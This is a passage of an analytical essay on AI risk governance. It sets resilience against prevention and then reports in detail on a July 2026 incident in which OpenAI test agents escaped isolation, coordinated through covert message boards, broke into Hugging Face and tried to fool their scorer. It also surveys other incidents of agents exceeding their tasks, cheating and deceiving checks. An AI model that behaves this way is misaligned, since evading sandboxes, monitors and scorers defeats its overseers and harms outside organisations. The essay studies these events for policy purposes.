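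NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because its makers had no way to restore the files. It was a weapon, so its makers lacked the profit motive that usually restrains ransomware attackers. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread within hours to multinational companies with offices in Ukraine.

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost its whole network to NotPetya, and lorries queued outside ports it could no longer run. Its staff rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in about ten days. They were lucky, because NotPetya had wiped every copy of the data that controlled access to the network except one in Ghana, on a machine that a power cut had taken offline. Maersk put its losses at $250–300 million. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million. The White House estimated total damage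 of more than $10 billion.

That is about 6% of the estimated cost of Fukushima, so the worst case to date supports Odlyzko. But Maersk's recovery depended partly on a power cut, and the damage crossed borders because so many companies ran the same software. In a Hoover Institution essay, the security analyst Dan Geer describes a danger on the level of national security from such cascades, in which one failure causes the next through connections nobody noticed.

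The record is also fairly short. The first worm to disrupt much of the internet appeared in 1988, and by the same rule of three that applies to nuclear war, 38 years without a catastrophe are compatible with an annual risk of up to about 8%. Odlyzko can also explain why the losses stayed small, which makes his case stronger than the record alone would. But his explanation holds only under certain conditions, and AI could change several of them.

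### Two ways to be safe

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, in which people cope with dangers after they appear and learn from them. A sea wall, which is a form of anticipation, works well if a flood comes where the engineers expected but doesn't help in a fire. Savings and spare hospital beds are forms of resilience, and they help people recover from both floods and fires.

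Wildavsky accepted anticipation for dangers that people can predict with confidence, but he thought most dangers are surprises. He argued that an authority trying to prevent all of them would waste resources on the wrong ones and block inventions that would have made people safer. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already objected, in the debate over nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only if the errors will be small and people will recognise them quickly. Wildavsky replied that giving up a technology also has dangers, but that general argument can't show that a particular technology's errors will be small.

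The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens later divided the options into four categories. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this scheme to AI in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Approach | How it works | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | estimate the risk first and reduce it if it is too high | hard to know the risks before people use a system |
| Precaution | hold a technology back until it seems safe | the same, and it delays the benefits |
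| Liability | make whoever caused the harm pay afterwards | hard to prove the cause, and may deter useful work |
| Resilience | prepare in advance to limit harm and recover from it | many separate organisations have to act |

Narayanan and Kapoor choose resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. They reject nonproliferation, which limits how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example by restricting chip exports, licensing developers, or banning open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). They expect enforcement to need ever harsher measures, because the knowledge to build such models has already spread and the cost of reaching any given capability level keeps falling. Nonproliferation also leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same defects. Their example is the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so well because most of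 the world ran Microsoft Windows.

Advocates of resilience would put defences where attacks arrive. Against phishing, that means email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Against biological weapons, it means controlling materials and equipment.

Most of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems, should help whatever AI turns out to be. They acknowledge, though, that one group of measures conflicts with the opposing view of AI. Releasing open models and encouraging more competitors would spread defensive tools widely but could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend these measures, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to reverse course. This is the weakest part of their plan, because a government can't reverse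 the release of a model.

### The exchange with Thompson

In the May 2026 essay on whether AI is normal, Thompson agreed with much of this. He accepted that it is normal for technologies to start arms races that end in a new balance, like those between locks and lockpicks or viruses and antivirus software. He also thought the American economy still looked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But he disagreed with them about catastrophic risk. AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and he thought this could justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

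Narayanan and Kapoor answered later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification, particularly if a less restrictive measure would work.

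They also clarified that their original argument about slow adoption covers jobs, which it protects because a company has to reorganise before it can replace its staff with AI. Slow adoption doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to reorganise. Safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

Their strongest evidence against restrictions comes from encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, limited its export, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and government decisions eventually undid most of the controls, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The controls also left behind a security flaw, which helps their case. To comply with the rules, companies had built deliberately weak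 encryption into software for foreign customers. Much of it remained, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers and websites into using it.

They argue that nuclear nonproliferation has worked better because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. They see no equivalent for AI. The most advanced chips come closest, but a finished model is a file that anyone can copy.

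None of this fully answers Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities. Wildavsky would have drawn the opposite conclusion from it, since a government that can't predict which abilities will appear can't know which to ban, and should prepare for surprises in general. But a developer can hold back a whole model without knowing everything it can do. Wildavsky's advice is better if the first surprise is likely to resemble NotPetya, but if it could be one from which nobody recovers, there is a good reason to hold the model back, even at the risk of losing something useful.

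Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience is hard to achieve. It requires a legislature to spend money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies to improve their defences. The US government is bad at all this and has done little so far, whereas restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the president. They think governments should learn to build resilience anyway, and warn that one cheaper way of training models could defeat a defence based mainly on restrictions. They may be right that resilience would work best, but the record of climate policy suggests that it may still be a mistake to rely on it.

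### How far behind the open models are

Much of this argument rests on the factual claim that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. According to the reply, open-weight models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has good reason to want a long lead, but he says that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). His figure is somewhat longer than the reply's, but both support the view that nobody can keep an ability scarce for years by acting alone.

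A lag of months can still mean a large difference in ability. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every three to four months, as Williams reported, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to a quarter as long, and a model twelve months behind can handle tasks an eighth to a sixteenth as long. Defenders with the leading model would therefore have a much better tool than attackers with an open one, but attackers would have today's leading abilities within about a year.

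Whether that is long enough depends on how fast defenders work. Microsoft had published a fix for the leaked Windows flaw 15 weeks before NotPetya struck, but many companies had not installed it. (The stolen passwords also let NotPetya into computers that had the fix.) A software company may write a fix in a few days, but a hospital may need months to install it, because the fix might stop a scanner or a drug pump from working.

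### Whether equal access favours defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that defenders gain when they and attackers have the same tools. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to see what makes it crash. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer without governments having to restrict fuzzers.

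A simplified example shows when this works. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defenders' AI tool finds 90 of them.

| Situation | Flaws the attackers can use |
|---|---|
| Defenders don't search; attackers' tool finds 90 | 90 |
| Defenders fix 90; attackers use the same tool | 0 |
| Defenders fix 90; attackers use an equally good tool that finds flaws independently | 9 |
| Defenders fix 90; attackers get a better tool that finds 99, including the first 90 | 9 |
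| Defenders get the better tool first and fix 99 | 0 |

Shared blind spots make a pair of AI monitors less effective, because both miss the same problems. In cybersecurity, shared blind spots help defenders if both sides have equal access to AI tools and the defenders search first, because the attackers' tools then find only flaws that the defenders have already fixed.

The table's figures also hold only if every user installs the fixes. If only 70% do, attackers can use all 90 flaws against the other 30%. They may not need to search for the flaws themselves, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what the maker fixed. Equal access therefore helps a large software company much more than it helps a rural hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, listing schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as at real risk. They also accept that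 AI may upset the balance between attack and defence for a time, as the first internet worms did.

The fuzzer comparison is also limited because a fuzzer typically finds an input that crashes a program, and a skilled person then has to work out how to turn the crash into a break-in. If an AI agent can do both and then steal the data, attackers need fewer skilled people, whose scarcity was one reason attacks were expensive.

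### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but, instead of putting it on general sale, gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that Mythos could knock out software that power plants, banks and armed forces depend on.

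*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that software makers including Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used Mythos privately to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. It suggests that a few weeks' lead may have been enough for these defenders. That is plausible for the companies that write the software, but NotPetya suggests their customers need longer. Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, mainly because it does little for organisations without a security team.

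The US government was less consistent. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with officials before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that the government banned Mythos over a vulnerability that, according to Anthropic, many openly available models shared. A ban that doesn't cover those models does little to prevent attacks, and because it was worldwide, it presumably also hindered defenders.

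This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor warned of in May. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins draw a different lesson, that officials improvised because they had not prepared. They want the government to build up its own technical staff and agree on standards for testing models, including open ones, before the next surprise. They fear that otherwise it will have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing.

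### A flaw nobody can patch

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, it is easy to multiply two large prime numbers but hard to recover them from the result. A weakness in the mathematics is worse than an ordinary bug because it affects every program that uses the method, however well written, and can only be fixed by replacing the method.

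The companies have not named the affected methods or published their own techniques. They told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders can't easily check this, and official statements were not entirely consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that on 2 December three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a separate notice, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

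Secrecy will probably not last long, because two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, and they acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. The delay it provides is useful because a replacement is ready. The US standards agency NIST had already approved new methods designed to withstand quantum computers, which may one day break the old ones. The new methods use different mathematics, and the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

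The preparation for quantum computers is some of the best evidence for resilience so far, because the work cryptographers spent years on turned out to protect against AI as well. But it will not protect everything. Spies may have been recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and replacing the encryption method will not protect those recordings. Many cars, electricity meters and factory machines also contain old cryptography that their owners can't easily update, so the date on which Anthropic finishes its own switch makes no difference to them.

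### Anthropic slows down

Anthropic began to restrain its own development a week before the cryptography statement. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay.

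In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead wants laws to slow it down. One of his proposals would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. He compares this to a control rod, the part of a reactor that slows the chain reaction. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

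The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated the effects with a model of how AI could speed up AI research. Lifland (2026) reports the results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated median delay, Lifland | Estimated delay to superintelligence, Gould and Bostock |
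|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | no estimate |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work | 37 days |
| Longer waiting period | for 60–90 days, about 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively | for 60 days, 126 days |

A six-week delay shrinks to a few days because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so training starts later but with better ones. The waiting periods have more effect because they slow the research itself, though researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low.

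The figures measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve security and alignment, and a few weeks of that work could matter more than a few days of delay. If thieves stole the most capable model's weights, its lead over attackers would disappear immediately. However, Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement. Amodei's own figure of 6–12 months suggests Lifland is right about what one country can achieve alone.

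| Step | Prevention | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic kept Mythos from the public | software makers used it to fix flaws |
| Cryptography statement | the companies kept their methods secret | they and others move to safer cryptography |
| Anthropic's pause | later releases and training, slower use in research, better protection of weights | only what others do with the extra time |

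In the first two cases, prevention gave people time, which they used to build resilience, so the two strategies complemented each other more than they competed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a modest version of this, since they think testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic's pause has not yet been paired with similar resilience work. Delaying a model by six weeks does not make a hospital safer unless someone uses that time to improve the hospital's security.

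### What resilience cannot do without

Cyberattacks have been tolerable because most of their harms are survivable. Maersk could not have rebuilt its network if NotPetya had killed its engineers. Biological attacks are a harder case for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch who buys dangerous supplies. These measures are sensible, but they aim to prevent an attack. Once a contagious pathogen is spreading, there is no backup to restore, and some of the losses are irreversible.

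Resilience also takes time to build. Leicht and Phillips-Robins contrast a software patch with vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for detecting new diseases, which take much longer to prepare. If a dangerous biological ability became widely available six months after the first model had it, that might be enough time to finish defences already under way, but it would be too short to build them from scratch. Gradual progress therefore helps only if governments act on the early warnings. Even without a sudden jump in AI abilities, governments can fall behind if each new ability spreads before they have adapted to the last.

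The last requirement is that the defender stays in control. NotPetya spread by itself, but it did nothing to stop Maersk's staff from wiping the computers and starting again. Human attackers already make recovery harder, and ransomware gangs often destroy the backups first. A misaligned AI system inside a network could do the same and keep looking for new ways in while staff repaired the damage. It would not need to make a profit or avoid police attention, though it might have other reasons to stay hidden.

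Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defences that work against misuse to work against misaligned AI too. That is reasonable for a system that has to break in from outside, since strong passwords and well-protected backups work against any kind of intruder, but less so for one that the defenders have already let in. Security teams increasingly use AI to find flaws, write fixes and watch for intruders. If the AI they relied on were misaligned, using more of it would not make them safer, and they would need people or simpler tools that could do the work without it. Developers already face a version of this problem because they test models for hacking ability on their own computers, and the July 2026 intrusion involving OpenAI and Hugging Face made such concerns more concrete.

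## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task) got out of the isolated environments of an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Without permission or instruction, they organised themselves and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident left a record of what hundreds of agents did and the reasoning they wrote down at the time, whereas comparisons of AI with burglars or bacteria are analogies.

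### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test at once. About 95% of those later involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service that supplied them with software, and they found ways to use it to leave one another messages and reach the internet.

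OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training asked others for a missing file. The company's longer technical report lists several later signs of trouble.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | a team saw an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access | the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the messages |
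| 27 June | a security tool flagged odd activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | the agents' activity knocked out the shared service | rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | did not notice the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in | asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
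| 19 July | a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | investigated, and linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July |
| 21 July | | told the public |

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, conducted an outside investigation of the agents' actions. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. A few agents assigned work to others. The agents agreed on ways to put a job on hold, and towards the end some signed their messages to prevent impersonation. They also got in one another's way and apologised for false alarms.

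According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI names four causes, one of which is reward hacking. During training, some agents had earned high scores by exploiting faults in how OpenAI had set up their tasks, and the scores reinforced the habit. OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as the run went on.

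Another cause was the agents' persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow.

The agents also communicated without authorisation. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams when they have a tool for it, and it thinks the habit spread to agents without one. Finally, agents picked up goals from one another. One agent paused after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on.

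The agents gained no score from all this effort. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, and they could have passed by submitting those flags. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag.

OpenAI (2026) first described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 gave the scorer as a reason and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. The difference matters because trying to defeat a safeguard against cheating goes beyond the ordinary cheating of looking up an answer.

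### Strategic hazard or engineering failure

On one reading, these agents were strategic hazards. They planned around the check they expected, and when automated filters blocked their next step, they looked for a way around them. Some ended their own runs early, giving up their chance of passing, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Bacteria can't give something up for a later gain in this way. Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found that agents had inserted false results into at least 96 of them, all as small experiments in disguising what an agent had done.

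The new message board is a more ambiguous case. OpenAI had erased the old one, and different agents set up a replacement a day after the tests restarted. That looks like a response to the erasure, but the agent that started the main board doesn't seem to have known about any earlier one. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents were using the old board, and training may have favoured copies that looked for such channels. In that case, selection produced the habit, as it produces drug resistance, and the agents then used the habit to carry out plans.

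The agents were not very good strategists. They spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist. When Hugging Face cancelled the credentials they had stolen, at least one agent took this for a technical fault and decided to wait until the service recovered. The agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning, and though they tried to deceive automated checks, they rarely tried to deceive people.

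The incident can also be read as a familiar kind of engineering failure. OpenAI had turned off many safeguards to measure its models' maximum capabilities. In later experiments, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack nearby systems, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. OpenAI says that its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

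The company responded much as a reactor operator might after a serious near miss. It stopped the test, shut down the research model, restricted network access and required monitoring for such tests. The missed warnings also have a precedent in nuclear power. A relief valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio 18 months before the same thing happened at Three Mile Island, but the lesson did not reach the operators there in time.

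This account is slightly too reassuring. OpenAI improved the monitors used in its review after it knew about the attack, so they may be better at catching this attack than the next one. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Luck also seems to have helped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, much of the activity had already died down.

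The incident may have been preventable even if the models planned around their controls. Bank traders also plan around rules, and supervisors still treat a bank failure as something that better supervision might have prevented. Anthropic took a similar view of break-ins by its own models. It blamed poor operational security, but also the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

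So at least some current AI agents are strategic hazards, and the condition that a hazard does not plan against its safeguards already fails for them. This failure is not yet serious enough to show a difference in kind, because more isolation and monitoring would probably have stopped these agents, and people could survive the mistake and switch them off.

The incident gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats deception as an engineering problem. The deception in July was easy to read afterwards, and the repairs were mostly ordinary security work. The incident fits less well with their claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, where slow adoption gives people time to filter out unreliable systems. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, which did its damage during the testing that was supposed to do this filtering.

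### An investigation on the company's terms

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI requested. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they could say whether it had removed anything important. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

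They needed that access because the agents had produced far more text than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of words, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They had no time to carefully check the counts of the agents' motives, so figures such as 97 out of 100 are provisional.

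When an aircraft crashes in the United States, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board leads the inquiry. It is independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator that approved the aircraft. It decides what to examine, can compel people to hand over evidence, and often takes a year or more. The airline and the manufacturer supply engineers and data but do not write the conclusions. The board then recommends changes, and the aviation regulator has to reply but can reject them.

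METR had asked for something closer to this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff, which could take months. The investigators got interviews, and more transcripts than they had at first. OpenAI did more than anyone could have forced it to do, and invited the investigators back when the first data proved incomplete. But the investigation still depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas air crash investigators don't need an airline's consent to get the flight recorder.

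The most serious gap is the omission of training, which leaves outsiders with only OpenAI's account of how its training produced these agents. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) also notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

### How often agents misbehave

The July incident was unusual in scale, but agents had often ignored their users' intentions before. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases that METR collected for a report published in May. In 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and deceived somebody about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR chose the cases partly because they were interesting and took many of them from documents that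 companies chose to publish, so the list does not measure how often such incidents occur.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it robust against efforts to shut it down. The July incident fits this judgement fairly well. METR also expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

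Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its own Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a separate test with internet access on and some safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

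Milder cases came to light in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around restrictions on real websites and submitted a form it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic considered the practical effects of these cases minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

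The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. It uses controlled tests to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

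Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Such a wide gap between two models from one company suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not fixed by its capability. OpenAI had the lowest rate within five months of the break-in, which also supports the engineering reading. However, a rate of 0.8% would still mean about 80 cases in 10,000 runs, and OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running in July. The test scenarios may prompt more cheating than everyday work does, but testers can count only the cheating they recognise.

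Telling agents not to cheat helps but is not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks with increasingly strict instructions. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions made four models cheat more often.

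### A narrow goal or a lasting one

There is now strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes work around restrictions, deceive automated checks and cooperate with other agents to finish a task, but it does not show that they have a lasting aim to gain power. Most of the reasoning published from the July incident is about passing a test. Anthropic similarly did not believe that its earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had "dangerous coherent goals", although it had seen the model misbehave to complete difficult tasks.

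A narrow goal is easier to manage because it usually ends with the task, and developers can often remove the cause by fixing the task. But the two kinds of goal are not always easy to separate. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 expressed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. OpenAI describes some agents that stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access that might help the group. Access helps with almost any goal, so an agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

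Narrow cheating may also lead to worse behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. The researchers could largely prevent this by telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem once they know about it. Anthropic has also published case studies of models acting on motives of their own, such as protecting another model. These can show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

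A few of the agents refused to join the attack, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would have involved manipulating a real person. But most of those that recognised the attack as outside their task took part anyway. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. The investigators had agreed not to examine certain questions, including whether the same agents would have gone on to do more serious harm.

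## The EU AI Act and the search for a measure of AI risk

The July break-in began during a test, mostly with a research model that OpenAI never planned to sell. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, fits this case poorly because its drafters sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, and then had to decide how to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. There is no agreed numerical measure of AI risk like those available to reactor regulators (core damage frequency), bank supervisors (value at risk) and climate negotiators (degrees of warming).

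### A law for products

The AI Act takes its approach from product safety law, as Hatz notes. A company that wants to sell a lift in the EU must state the lift's purpose, check it against technical standards, and take responsibility for the result. The European Commission applied the same idea to AI when it proposed the law in 2021. The Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk.

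| Level | Examples | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | social scoring, emotion recognition at work | a ban |
| High | sorting job applications, marking exams, safety parts of surgical robots | risk management, human oversight, documentation and checks before sale |
| Limited | chatbots, generated images | telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | spam filters | nothing extra |

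This works only if a product has an intended purpose. A program that sorts job applications has one, but a large language model can also write poems and explain chemistry, and its developer can't list everything people will do with it. If lawmakers had called every such model high-risk because someone might use it to mark exams, the same requirements would have applied when people used it to write poems. Regulating only the uses would have made a small firm that built an exam marker on someone else's model responsible for behaviour it could not inspect.

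ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

### Duties that come with the model

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. They must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

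Developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Chin (2025) reports in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that the code lists four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also covers how fast a harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it. On paper, then, companies already have to manage loss of control under an ordinary regulatory regime.

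The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes out just over the line:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵

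Compute has practical advantages as a measure. A developer knows it before training ends, and can't easily hide a very large data centre. But it doesn't measure how capable the resulting model is. DeepSeek's V3, the base for the model that surprised American officials in January 2025, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, using about 37 billion parameters for each token. That gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Letting a finished model reason for longer also makes it more capable without adding to its training compute.

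The 10²⁵-operation threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about a ninth of that in two years. The Commission can designate individual smaller models as posing systemic risk, and developers above the threshold can argue that their models do not. Compute is therefore best understood as a way to decide which models to examine, rather than as a substitute for examining them.

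### The product rules arrive last

Most of the general-purpose chapter already applies, although it was a late addition. In July 2026 the EU postponed the product rules for high-risk AI, which were at the centre of the original proposal, through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

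| Date | What applies | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | first eight bans | unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | duties for general-purpose models | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | most other rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models | unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | new |
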